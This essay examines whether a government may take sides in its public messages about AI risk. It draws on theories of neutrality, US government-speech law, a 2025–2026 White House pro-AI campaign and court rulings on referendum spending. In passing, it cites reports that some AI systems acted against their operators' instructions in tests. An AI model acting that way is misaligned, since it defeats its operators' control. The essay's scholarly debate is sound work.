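# Government neutrality in public information about AI risk

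## What neutrality asks of a government that speaks about AI risk

A government takes a side in a dispute among its citizens whether it tells them that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, or that AI is an ordinary tool, under control, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. Either way, it uses public money and official authority to do so. Political philosophers discuss such conduct under the heading of state neutrality, a principle that in its usual form requires a state to stay neutral between its citizens' rival ideas of a good life, above all their religions. *Neutrality, Political* traces the principle to two older liberal commitments, religious toleration and the ending of official churches. Extending it to AI takes some argument, because people who disagree about AI risk disagree partly about facts, and few people want a state to stay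 neutral on factual questions such as whether a bridge is safe.

### Why states owe neutrality

The best-known reason for neutrality is equal respect. Charles Larmore argues that people can think and act on reasons, and that respecting them in politics means relying on principles the state can justify to each of them. Martha Nussbaum adds that people's doctrines are so much a part of their search for meaning that official contempt for a doctrine ranks its believers below other citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* sets out both arguments and the usual reply from perfectionists, who hold that a state may promote better ways of living over worse ones. They reply that people can revise their opinions when they meet new evidence, so a state that backs a sound opinion and publishes its reasons treats them as rational and seems to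 respect them.

The reply seems mostly right for AI. Unlike a religion, an estimate of the odds that AI escapes control usually isn't central to who a person is, so it is no great insult to hear a minister give different odds. The argument is somewhat stronger where an opinion about AI rests on a moral conviction, for instance that no machine should decide who lives and who dies.

The argument from fair competition applies better to official messages about AI. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), imagines a town that builds an expensive lacrosse facility out of general taxes and builds nothing comparable for anyone else. Residents who dislike lacrosse or don't care about it pay for other people's pursuits and have less left for their own. An official campaign about AI has the same structure, because some taxpayers must fund a message they reject, whether it warns of a danger they think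 imaginary or plays down one they think grave. The unfairness grows near an election, when the people who control the official message are also competing for votes. Greene (2013), in *Government Endorsement*, defends a wide freedom for governments to take sides, but accepts that a ruling party may not use the apparatus of the state to urge voters to keep it in office. A party comes close to that line if it has staked its record on rapid AI growth and buys a reassuring publicity campaign in the months before a vote, or if it runs on fear of AI and buys a frightening one.

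Governments also get things wrong. Patten reports that defenders of neutrality commonly doubt that any actual state would reliably identify the better ways of living, and finds this doubt reasonable partly because a state can simply refrain from trying. A government is just as fallible about AI, and it has its own interests. It may want the tax revenue and the weapons, or the extra powers that come with an emergency. But it can't avoid judging the danger so easily, because it needs some opinion of it to buy AI systems, regulate them and answer for accidents. Its fallibility is a better reason to publish its evidence and correct its errors than to say nothing.

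Patten treats neutrality as a weighty reason that stronger reasons can override, and a grave enough danger might provide one.

### Three senses of neutrality

Patten distinguishes between a state's intentions, the policy it adopts, and the effects it can expect that policy to have. A test of neutrality can apply to any of the three. Under *neutrality of aim*, the state does not act with the intention of making one disputed view prevail. Under *neutrality of effect*, the state's acts leave no disputed view better or worse placed than before. Under *neutrality of treatment*, Patten's own proposal, the state's policy helps or hinders rival views equally, whatever the outcome.

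John Rawls drew the contrast between aim and effect in *Political Liberalism* (1993). A state that was neutral in effect would have to avoid doing anything that made people more likely to adopt one view of the good than another, or else cancel or compensate for the effect. Rawls thought his own theory of justice passed the test of aim and failed the test of effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* observe that other neutralists, too, generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside. Patten's objection to the test of effect is that almost nothing passes it. Even the basic liberties make dull and unpopular ways of life harder to sustain, since people are free to leave them. An accurate count of AI accidents would also fail if people read it and changed their minds.

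Neutrality of aim has the opposite fault. Suppose legislators give the majority church official status, with no opinion on whether its teaching is true, because they expect this to raise the state's authority in citizens' eyes and make the state more effective. They pass the test of aim, since their aim is good administration, but they fail the test of treatment, and a member of any other church would hardly call the arrangement neutral.

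Another of Patten's examples shows how a government can be neutral in how it treats people but not in how its actions affect them. A local authority opens a field to any group that wants to play a team sport. Many residents play softball, but too few want to play cricket to make up a game. The softball players therefore gain a great deal and the cricketers almost nothing, even though the authority has treated both groups alike.

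Suppose a ministry that only wants more research offers grants, on identical terms, to any group that will study the dangers of AI and publish its findings. Nine in ten applicants already believe the dangers are grave. The ministry is neutral in its aim and in its treatment of applicants, but the worried view still ends up better placed. Now suppose the ministry pays only for computing time, because receipts for computing are easy to check. Groups that run large experiments on AI systems get their costs covered, while groups that study biased hiring by interviewing job applicants get nothing. The ministry still doesn't want either view to prevail, but it no longer treats them equally.

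On Joseph Raz's account in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), a government that keeps quiet, neither helping nor hindering anyone, may still fail to be neutral. Neutrality in Raz's primary sense means helping or hindering the parties "to an equal degree", and doing so because the effect is equal, which makes it closer to neutrality of effect than to Patten's version. It leaves open how to judge a party that does neither. Iwasa (2010), in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, defends Raz and discusses his main example. Uruguay had no dealings with either side in the war between Somalia and Ethiopia. Suppose it could have supplied both with a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. If withholding the commodity hinders the country that lacks it, Uruguay must start shipping it to be neutral. But in the ordinary sense of the word, a country that starts supplying one belligerent is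 no longer neutral.

Whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline from which one measures help and harm. Raz saw no rational ground for preferring one baseline to another. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the belligerents' own rational expectations about outside help supply the baseline. Iwasa answers that these expectations vary with what each party assumes.

Official silence about AI raises the same difficulty. Silence helps whichever side is louder, whether that is AI companies advertising reassurances or a campaign raising alarm about AI. Someone who judges silence against the existing debate will call it neutral, but someone who judges it against a debate between equals will not. Raz also discussed Alan Montefiore's example of a father who stays out of a quarrel between his two children, knowing that the stronger one will win. The father may well be neutral, but he is still unfair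 to the weaker child.

Iwasa concludes that political neutrality is almost impossible. This is hard to reject if neutrality means affecting everyone equally, but easier to reject if it means treating everyone equally, because a state can control how it treats people. Patten gives three ways to treat people equally. A state can leave a matter to private choice under general rules, which for AI would mean free debate with no official line. It can supply something that every side uses, such as a fire service or, for AI, a public register of incidents. Or it can help each side in its own way, as a town does when it builds a rink and a pool as well as a skateboard park. For AI, this would mean spreading research grants over rival schools of thought, which is difficult because someone has to decide how many schools there are.

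### Furthering a viewpoint and restricting one

Earlier writers on toleration had a narrower concern. In *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), Locke accepted that the magistrate could argue with citizens about religion, as anyone else might, but objected to penalties: "it is one thing to persuade, another to command". In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill took it as already settled that no government may prescribe opinions to its people or choose which arguments they hear. His reason was that silencing even one dissenter robs the rest of the human race, including later generations. Both arguments are against silencing people, so neither counts against a government that merely states its view.

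To *further* a viewpoint is to help it along by stating, advertising or funding it, while leaving others free to dispute it. To *restrict* a viewpoint is to make it harder or riskier for others to express, by ban, threat, penalty or condition. Greene finds the same division in American law, under which the state may not regulate private speech merely because it is persuasive but may do a great deal of persuading itself. US constitutional law does not require government speech (a message the state itself chooses and delivers) to be neutral between viewpoints. A government can therefore respect everyone's freedom of speech and still breach neutrality. For example, if it furthers a warning about AI and offers the doubters nothing, it treats the two views unequally even though it restricts nobody.

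A state has many ways to act on opinion about AI. They run roughly from mildest to harshest:

1. Publish. An agency posts its assessment of AI where anyone who looks for it can read it.
2. Advertise. The agency puts its message in front of people who were not looking, through paid advertisements, school lessons or museum displays.
3. Fund. The state pays researchers, charities or artists whose work supports the message.
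4. Attach conditions. The state pays only those who agree to say certain things about AI, or to leave certain things unsaid. Where the price of the benefit is giving up a right, such as the right to voice an opinion, lawyers speak of an *unconstitutional condition*.
5. Withdraw information. An agency deletes or rewrites its own earlier reports, warnings or data.
6. Press. Officials lean informally on a company, publisher or university to drop or change what it says, a practice known as *jawboning*.
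7. Punish. The state fines, sues, dismisses or prosecutes someone because of what that person said about AI, which is *retaliation*.

A government furthers a view by publishing or advertising it, and restricts a view by pressuring or punishing people for it. Funding also furthers a view, but it involves some compulsion because taxpayers can't decline to contribute. Mang, in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism*, calls this coercion indirect and holds that the benefit to citizens' welfare can justify it. Conditions on funding and withdrawals of information are harder to classify. A grant for measuring the failures of AI systems has to require that the money be spent on that, which silences no one, but a rule that grant-holders may never criticise official policy, even on their own time, plainly silences them. Replacing an outdated page is milder than most advertising, while deleting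 the only public record of a dangerous test is much worse.

### One sentence, four claims

"AI risk" covers harms ranging from voice-cloning scams and automated decisions that discriminate against job applicants or borrowers to the possibility that people lose control of very capable systems, which in the extreme case could mean human extinction. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes two stereotyped camps, one concerned with social harms that are already happening and the other with extinction, and shows that many people fit neither. Members of the first camp complain that talk of extinction draws money and regulators away from present harms. If neutrality is judged by effect, a government can therefore fail to be neutral when it loudly endorses one group's concerns, because doing so can set back another group.

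A government could warn that "advanced AI may escape human control, so its development must slow", or reassure the public that "AI remains under human control, so its development must speed up". Each of these invented statements makes four claims, some of them implicit.

| Claim | In the warning | In the reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Observed fact | Some existing systems have acted against their operators' instructions | Existing systems have done what their operators told them |
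| Probability | More advanced systems have a real chance of escaping control | That chance is negligible |
| Acceptable risk | The chance is too high to take for the sake of the benefits | The benefits are worth whatever chance remains |
| Policy | Development must slow | Development must speed up |

A state has little to be neutral about when it reports an observed fact, such as whether an AI system disobeyed an instruction in a given test. An agency that gave equal space to people who deny a well-documented result would create a *false balance*, presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one. Even a theory friendly to neutrality can allow for this. Under Steven Wall's proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the state should be neutral only between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse. By analogy, a state need not be neutral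 between factual claims that the evidence can rank. But neutrality also matters when a state chooses which results to publicise. A ministry that publicises every test an AI system failed and none that it passed, or the reverse, can help only one view even if every statement it makes is accurate.

The word "may" doesn't convey probability, since it fits both a one-in-a-million chance and a one-in-three chance. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is one of the root disagreements between the two camps. Averaging the estimates does not make an agency neutral, as an example from Iwasa helps to show. If two people want a good in amounts of −4 and 6, the state can choose the midpoint, 1, but if a third person wants exactly 1, that choice takes the third person's side. Similarly, an agency that averages two experts' estimates of 10 and 50 per cent and announces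 30 sides with a third expert who says 30. The agency does better to publish the range and explain how each expert reached a figure. If it must give a single estimate, neutrality of aim is the useful test, and the agency can apply it by asking whether it would have given the same number had that number favoured the opposite policy.

Two people can agree that a risk is one in a hundred and still disagree about whether to take it. That is a dispute about values, and theories of neutrality apply to it almost unchanged. Bristow and colleagues separate it from the dispute over likelihood. They associate the camp worried about extinction with utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, and the camp worried about present harms with a special concern for the people who are worst off. A computer scientist in a government laboratory may know more than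 other citizens about the odds, but is no better placed to judge how much danger is worth accepting for a cure for a disease. Patten holds that the state's reason to be neutral is stronger where a policy touches people's moral outlook. An agency can respect that by describing the danger and the benefits and saying that whether the risk is acceptable is a political judgement. An agency that calls AI "too dangerous" or "perfectly safe" makes that judgement itself while appearing to report a measurement.

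A government cannot be neutral about policy in the same way, because it must have one. If it declines to slow AI development, development continues at its present speed, and the people who wanted it slower have lost. Neutrality can still govern how the government argues for its choice: whether it leaves opponents free to answer, keeps state resources out of its re-election campaign, and speaks in its own name. Greene thinks a state should acknowledge its messages rather than hide behind hired speakers who seem to be private citizens. The government should also justify the word "so", which connects its claims about AI to its policy. Someone may accept the fact, the probability and the judgement that the risk is too high, and still prefer compulsory safety tests to a slowdown, or fear that a slowdown at home would give the lead to a less careful country. The reassuring sentence has the same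 gap, since AI could be entirely under control and a government might still have good reasons, such as protecting jobs, not to speed it up.

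## The view that a government may take sides if it silences no one

The most permissive position on official messages about AI is that a government may promote one view of AI risk as strongly as it likes, whether to warn or to reassure, provided that everyone else stays free to contradict it. American courts apply much the same rule to government speech on any subject.

### Why governing takes advocacy

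Governments argue for things every day. Health ministries tell people to stop smoking, armies advertise for recruits, and ministers defend their bills on the radio. Jamal Greene (2022), in *Government Counterspeech*, thinks it absurd to expect officials to do such things without favouring a viewpoint, since speaking means choosing one thing to say over another. (He is not Abner Greene, who wrote *Government Endorsement*.) In AI policy, a government has to explain what it fears when it makes companies test their systems, and what it hopes to gain when it subsidises data centres.

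Advocacy also lets voters judge the government's position. Ministers who slowed AI development and refused to say why would be harder to hold to account than ministers who published an alarming forecast that proved wrong. The Supreme Court has reasoned that if citizens dislike the government's position, "newly elected officials later could espouse some different or contrary position".

Another argument for this view is that critics remain free to answer. In 1927 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for false speech, where time allows, is "more speech, not enforced silence". Greene connects this to an argument by the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A censor who bans a claim because adults might believe it replaces their reasoning with the state's, while an official who answers the claim lets them reason for themselves. Critics' freedom to respond also limits the damage when the government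 is wrong. If an agency announces that AI cannot escape control, a scientist who disagrees can publish the counter-evidence the same day.

Taxpayers who reject the government's message still have to pay for it. Supporters reply that this is true of almost everything a state does, as when pacifists pay for the army, and that giving each objector a veto would make shared government impossible. The reply shows that objectors have no special grievance about speech, but it doesn't make their treatment equal.

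### How US law reached this rule

The Supreme Court developed its doctrine in cases unrelated to technology. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), doctors challenged regulations that barred federally funded family-planning projects from recommending abortion or referring patients for it. The Court upheld the regulations by five votes to four, reasoning that the government may fund one activity without funding its alternative, and that the doctors could still speak about abortion outside the project. Later judgments interpreted the decision as resting on the idea that the counselling was the government's own speech, though the majority had not relied on that idea.

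*Board of Regents v. Southworth* (2000) concerned a compulsory fee that the University of Wisconsin distributed among student groups. Some students objected to funding groups whose opinions they detested. The Court allowed such a fee but required the university to distribute the money without regard to viewpoint, because it was funding other people's speech. The Court added that when a government promotes its own policies, it answers to voters instead.

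In *Johanns v. Livestock Marketing Association* (2005), cattle producers objected to a charge of one dollar a head that paid for beef advertising, including the slogan "Beef. It's What's for Dinner." The Court held that the advertisements were government speech because Congress had set the overall message and the Department of Agriculture could veto any wording. The Court wrote that citizens can challenge being made to support private speech but "have no First Amendment right not to fund government speech" (quoted in Greene).

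In *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009), a Utah town with a donated Ten Commandments monument in its park had refused a monument offered by Summum, a small religious group. All nine justices sided with the town. Permanent monuments in a public park normally count as the government's speech, even when donated by private parties, because the government selects them and visitors associate them with it.

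In *Shurtleff v. Boston* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled against Boston for refusing to let a man raise a Christian flag at City Hall. The city had let outside groups raise flags of their choice there, and over twelve years it had hosted 284 such ceremonies without turning anyone away. Because Boston had never tried to control what the flags expressed, the Court held that they were private speech and that the refusal was viewpoint discrimination.

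*Arizona Free Enterprise Club v. Bennett* (2011) fits this history badly. Arizona used to give publicly financed candidates extra money when a privately financed opponent outspent them, and the Court struck the scheme down as a burden on the opponent's speech. Greene finds this puzzling, because the state was only helping someone to reply. Taken literally, the ruling might stop an agency from spending money to rebut a particular critic of its AI policy, which the other cases plainly allow. He suspects the justices were reacting more narrowly to the use of public money to tilt an election.

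### Deciding whose message it is

Since a state may favour a viewpoint only in its own speech, officials have an incentive to claim that other people's speech is the state's. To decide whose speech it was in *Shurtleff*, Justice Stephen Breyer asked whether governments had traditionally used this kind of expression to speak, whether the public would think the government was speaking, and how far the government had actually shaped the message. In *Walker v. Texas Division, Sons of Confederate Veterans* (2015), the justices split five to four over whether designs on Texas number plates were the state's speech. The majority thought they were, so Texas could reject a design bearing the Confederate flag, while the dissenters thought that drivers were speaking.

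Suppose a ministry runs a website where any researcher may post an assessment of an AI system. After accepting everything for years, it removes the assessments that report dangerous behaviour and says that the website is government speech. Under the reasoning in *Shurtleff*, the ministry would probably lose a legal challenge, whether it removed those assessments or the reassuring ones. It would have a much stronger case if it had commissioned and edited every assessment from the start.

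In *Shurtleff*, Justice Samuel Alito objected to the third question because a censor also shapes the message. In his view, a government speaks only when someone authorized to speak for it deliberately expresses the government's own message, and even then it may not use means that abridge private speech. His version comes closest to the principle that a state may take sides if it silences no one.

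Officials also have opinions of their own. *Lindke v. Freed* (2024) concerned a city manager in Michigan who deleted a resident's comments from his Facebook page. The Court held that an official's social-media activity counts as the state's only if the official had actual authority to speak for the state and purported to use it. By this test, a science minister who shares thoughts about robots with friends online speaks as a private citizen, but speaks for the state when announcing the ministry's position on the same page.

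### Equality and forecasts

Corey Brettschneider, a political theorist, argues that a democracy sometimes has a duty to take sides. In *When the State Speaks, What Should It Say?* (2012), he describes two societies it should avoid becoming. In the Hateful Society, the state protects racist speech but never criticizes it, and bigotry spreads. In the Invasive State, officials intrude on families and private associations to eliminate bigotry. His alternative is "democratic persuasion", in which the state protects the racist's right to speak but uses its speeches, schools, public holidays and subsidies to explain why racism is wrong. The state may not coerce anyone into changing their mind. It may defend only the ideal of free and equal citizenship and criticize only views hostile to that ideal, so it may not take sides on most religious and philosophical beliefs.

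The argument depends on a connection between the right to free speech and the value of equality. The state protects everyone's speech because it regards citizens as free and equal. When it defends equality, it is explaining why even a racist has rights.

Free speech has no comparable connection to a forecast about AI. Someone who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 40 per cent can both fully accept equal rights. On Brettschneider's terms, then, a government should not present either estimate as part of good citizenship, or treat people who reject it as enemies of democracy. Forecasts also go out of date. A school can teach equality with steady conviction because no test result could show that citizens are not equals. But a single year's events could refute a confident forecast about AI in either direction, and an official who had taught it as doctrine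 would find it hard to retract.

His argument does cover parts of the AI debate. A state can tell employers that software must not reject applicants because of their race, or tell citizens that political power should stay with people they elect. Both messages defend equal citizenship directly. To take a position on the forecast itself, a government needs a more ordinary justification, which is that it has to act and should explain its reasons. That justifies telling citizens what officials believe and why, but not a programme for changing what citizens believe.

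### Counterspeech and its limits

Greene first imagines an airborne pandemic in which people falsely claim that face masks increase the risk of infection. The First Amendment doesn't let the government censor the claims, so he considers what else it might do. It could post its own evidence, ask or pay influencers to share it, or reply to individual posts. The most extreme option he considers is hiring a firm whose bots flood the threads of people who spread the claims and insult their intelligence.

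He has no objection to the government posting its own evidence, and he proposes six considerations for judging the rest. The first is purpose. Correcting a harmful falsehood is a good purpose, and winning an election or denigrating a group is a bad one. The second is form. A speech or press conference deserves more latitude than a subsidy scheme because it is close to an official's own opinion. The government should also disclose that it is the source, and it should be one voice among many, because official speech is more troubling where few others can be heard. It should keep public resources out of party contests. Government speech need not be neutral, he writes, "but it ideally should not be personal", so the government may call a claim misinformation but should not call the speaker a liar.

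Greene also worries about the volume of government speech. During the First World War, the US government's Committee on Public Information employed about 150,000 people to promote the war through posters, films and speeches. Greene thinks relentless promotion at some point becomes "compelled listening", although he can't say when. He doubts that judges could apply these ideas as a legal test, and he also offers them to officials deciding what to say and to citizens judging those officials.

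His mask example only partly fits AI. The government in the example had reliable evidence that masks work. If a campaigner or company misreports the result of an AI safety test, an agency can correct the record in the same way. Officials can also give reasons for disagreeing with an estimate of the odds that AI escapes control, but if they label it misinformation, they claim a certainty that forecasts rarely have.

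### The White House's promotion of AI

The Trump administration has tested this view at length. Near the end of 2025, Bloomberg's *AI Boom Driving Trump's Economy Turns Into a Political Liability* (2025) reported that Trump was vowing to do everything he could for AI just as voters began to express doubts. Smith's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* (2025) reported that the White House had no ready-made message and was trying out one about a new space race, this time against China. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, promises that "Under President Trump, our Nation will win" and looks forward to "a new Golden Age".

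In November 2025, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public hostility to AI on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). In January 2026 he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that he feared a "fit of pessimism", and that 1,200 different state laws on AI could make America lose the AI race. He cited a survey in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, saw AI as more beneficial than harmful (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*).

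For a while the administration softened its tone. A legislative framework from early 2026 acknowledged that "some Americans feel uncertain" about how AI would affect their children or their electricity bills, according to City Journal, a magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute. Axios' *AI optimism collides with public fear* (2026) reported that in March Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, insisted the administration could be bullish about AI and still address people's fears.

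The tone hardened in September, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and calls for regulation followed. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks suggested the resignation was "orchestrated". On 14 September, Trump called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking panic, and told a technology conference by telephone that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). Three days later, Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and many of its members work on the dangers of AI.

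On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their letters, reports and websites. The stated purpose was to reflect "the limitless opportunities" of the technology. "Superintelligence" usually means an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the order instead applies the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. That definition includes spam filters. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House considered anyone who still said "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY!" *Trump: Anyone saying "AI" is "THE ENEMY!"* (Scribner, 2026) notes that the order set no penalty for using the old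 term and that the White House was still using it. When an Axios reporter asked the government's America.gov chatbot about AI, it replied that the executive branch used the new term, "not the older term you used".

Trump qualified his reassurance. On the day of the renaming, he announced an accord with the leaders of AI companies that would include internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 December, he said that AI "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

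Several private campaigns pursued the same agenda, but no government has to answer for them. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a $100 million effort to promote Trump's AI policy during the 2026 midterm elections. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* reports that his organisation, the Innovation Council, does not have to disclose its donors and that he doesn't plan to name them. Another group, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, pledged more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI. Critics of AI also organised, and more than 60 Trump loyalists signed a letter from the group Humans First asking him to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists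 had a role in the group's origins, which led some of Trump's allies to ask whether it was a front for wealthy interests.

### How the campaign fares

The official messages discussed here meet this view's main condition, since they silenced nobody by themselves. Giella reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", that Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and demanded a ban on superintelligence, and that Representative Ted Lieu predicted Congress would ignore the new term. Newsom's order is also government speech, on the other side, and the same rule protects it. The federal order governs what agencies write in their own name, and a government may choose its own vocabulary even when the choice is advertising.

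Greene's standards are harder to meet. The messages mostly disclosed their source, since the president signed his posts and the website carries his name. They also competed with many other voices. But "sick conspiracy" and "THE ENEMY!" attack people, as does the suggestion that a named researcher's resignation was staged. Sacks could have said that Coxon's fears were mistaken and explained why. A president who thought AI dangerous would fail in the same way by calling optimists paid agents of chip makers.

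The speaker's power makes the fault worse. Greene would treat harsh words from a police department differently from the same words from a public library, because the police can make life difficult for the people they criticise. A president directs prosecutors and regulators. Trump wrote the October post in the name of the White House, which makes it hard to excuse as a private opinion. The post wasn't itself a threat, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may criticise private speakers forcefully as long as they don't coerce them. A defender of this view can therefore call the post both lawful and an abuse of office.

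### Whether voters can correct the message

Voters cannot punish a government for a message if they don't know that the government sent it. Greene takes American examples from the legal scholar Gia Lee. Federal officials once secretly reviewed television scripts to check whether they were sufficiently anti-drug, and agencies produced imitation news reports that local stations broadcast without naming the source. Viewers who didn't know of the government's role also couldn't allow for its interest in the story.

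Many of the advertisements in *Johanns* bore the words "Funded by America's Beef Producers". Justice David Souter argued in dissent that readers would never guess the government was responsible, so voters could not hold it accountable. The majority answered that the ranchers were complaining about having to pay, and that what the audience realised was irrelevant to that complaint. The Court thus exempted government speech from neutrality partly because voters can hold the government accountable for it, yet allowed the government to speak in a way that hides its responsibility from them.

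Defenders can meet the objection by requiring the state to put its name to what it says. The legal scholar Helen Norton proposed in 2008 that a government should be able to invoke the doctrine only if it claims the message as its own when it authorises it and the audience can tell who is speaking. Greene suggests a public database of the government's online activity, including any posts that it asks others to promote. Federal spending law also restricts covert propaganda. An honest government loses little under such rules, since it gains nothing from hiding. Private dissidents sometimes need anonymity to avoid retaliation, but the theory requires that voters be able to retaliate against a government.

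Disclosure worked well enough in one private campaign. According to *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025), the New York legislator Alex Bores's campaign got a boost when Leading the Future, a political fund with $100 million behind it, attacked him. Bores could tell voters who was against him. The Innovation Council's donors are harder to campaign against. MediaPost describes the council as a former official's project and reports no official control over its advertisements, so voters have no reason so far to hold the White House responsible for them. If officials did approve the wording, the advertisements could count as government speech under *Johanns*, and voters would need to know about the approval. The same would be true of Humans First if a government that wanted more alarm were secretly directing it.

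The line between official and private speech was already unclear in July 2025. The administration launched its AI Action Plan at an event hosted, according to Fortune (July 2025), by a coalition of legislators and technology investors and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Listeners knew that Sacks worked for the president but could not always tell when he was speaking on the president's behalf.

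Voters may fail to correct even a message the government signs, because each election covers hundreds of issues. Smith observes that Trump barely mentioned AI in the 2024 campaign, which was about immigration, prices and culture, so few people who voted for him can have been endorsing his view of AI risk. The first signs of an AI backlash appeared in the state elections of November 2025, and the backlash helped Democrats win in Virginia and New Jersey. But Fortune (December 2025) traced it largely to data centres and household electricity bills. A vote cast in anger over electricity bills is not a judgement on whether AI could escape control, and it doesn't show the losing side which official statement was wrong. Voters also cannot vote out Trump, who is barred from running for president again, or Sacks, who was not elected.

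Defenders reply that elections are an equally blunt check on decisions about wars and taxes, and that few people would prefer judges to decide which forecasts a government may publish. The comparison is partly fair, but a publicity campaign is meant to change what voters believe about AI, so it influences the people who are supposed to judge it in a way that a tax does not. Some critics add that the campaign crowds out rival voices even where everyone is free to speak.

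Defenders can also point to corrections between elections. Congress twice rejected attempts to block state laws on AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), and Republicans such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley warned about AI while their party's president promoted it. The softer framework of early 2026 followed a poll in which 57 per cent of registered voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits and 34 per cent thought the opposite. Public pressure can evidently change an official message without an election, but this change didn't last, since the "hoax" posts came within months. The freedom to answer back does more than elections to make this view workable. Newsom contradicted the renaming order within a day, while Americans will not choose another president until 2028.

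## The view that official information must be balanced

Governor Newsom could answer the White House's renaming order with an order of his own. Most people who disagree with an official message about AI can't reply on anything like that scale, yet their taxes help pay for the message. Some courts and scholars therefore hold governments to a stricter standard. On this view, a government may tell citizens what it knows about AI, and ministers may say what they think, but the state may not spend public money to persuade people to take one side of an ongoing dispute.

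### Money that belongs to people on both sides

A public report on what AI systems have done in tests can be useful both to people who fear that AI will escape human control and to people who think that fear is a fantasy. A publicity campaign benefits only one side, and the other side's taxes help pay for arguments against its own view. William Brennan, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in a 1953 case about a New Jersey school board that public funds "belong equally to the proponents and opponents of the proposition".

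A government leaflet can present both the case for alarm about AI and the case against it, so that neither side's taxpayers pay only for the other side's opinion. Defenders of official advocacy reply that pacifists pay for the army too. But a country must either have an army or do without one, and either choice goes against someone's view. The state may also have to choose an AI policy that some taxpayers dislike, but that doesn't require making them pay to advertise it.

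The view leaves officials a good deal of freedom. A minister may defend a policy in parliament or on the radio, and an agency may publish its assessment with reasons. Its supporters object to campaigning, in which the state chooses a conclusion and then buys whatever slogans, airtime and repetition will persuade people of it. The objection applies equally to the slogans "AI is under control" and "AI could kill us all".

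### Two rulings on spending before a vote

Courts have enforced the principle most firmly when citizens were about to vote. In June 1974, Californians voted on whether the state should borrow $250 million for parks and historical sites. The day before the vote, a taxpayer named Sam Stanson sued the director of the state parks department, William Penn Mott, accusing him of spending more than $5,000 of public money to get the measure passed. Stanson alleged that the department had sent out promotional material, some written by a private group campaigning for the measure, and had assigned three staff members to the effort.

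In *Stanson v. Mott* (1976), the Supreme Court of California unanimously allowed the case to proceed. It held that an agency may not use public money to promote one side in an election unless the legislature has clearly and explicitly authorised it. An agency may give voters a "fair presentation" of the relevant facts. Following Brennan, the court took this to include unwelcome facts, such as the higher taxes that a new school would bring.

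The court classed bumper stickers, posters and television spots as campaigning. It classed as information a factual answer to a citizen's enquiry, or sending an employee to explain the department's view to a group that has asked to hear it. In less clear cases, judges look at the "style, tenor and timing" of the publication, so a brochure can count as campaigning even if it never tells anyone how to vote. The court also allowed agencies to lobby legislators, who expect interested parties to make their case. It left open whether a legislature could lawfully authorise a publicly funded election campaign.

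The Irish courts faced that harder question when the government asked voters in 1995 to remove the constitutional ban on divorce. Parliament had voted £500,000 for publicity, and the government planned to spend more than £400,000 of it on newspaper advertisements and leaflets urging a Yes vote. It had also arranged to send every household a pamphlet setting out both sides. Patricia McKenna, a Green politician, sued over the Yes campaign.

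A week before the poll, the Supreme Court of Ireland ruled four to one in *McKenna v. An Taoiseach and Others (No. 2)* (1995) that the spending was unconstitutional. Mr Justice O'Flaherty reasoned that it put the voting rights of those who favoured the change above the rights of those who opposed it. Neither the mildness of the advertisements nor the small sum spent was a defence. Mrs Justice Denham saw no difference in principle between £500,000 and £50 million, and said the case was not about the merits of the government's message.

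The judges left the government free to speak. O'Flaherty thought it unrealistic to expect ministers to be neutral about a proposal they had put to the people, and he saw nothing wrong with their campaigning, giving interviews or travelling in official cars. But they could not fund a campaign with public money. Mr Justice Egan dissented, finding no law against the spending. Parliament had set the money aside for the referendum without saying how to use it, so he thought the government could decide.

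Voters lifted the ban by about 9,000 votes, and Des Hanafin, an opponent of divorce, tried to have the result overturned. According to The Irish Times' *Evidence of effect on voters "speculative"*, Mr Justice Lynch found that the campaign had been wrongful but not misleading, and that nobody had shown that it measurably influenced voters. The Irish Times' *Five judges of Supreme Court unanimously reject challenge to the divorce referendum* reported that Hanafin's appeal also failed. The Irish rule therefore protects neutrality of treatment, since the government wronged its opponents by funding only one side, whether or not this changed any votes.

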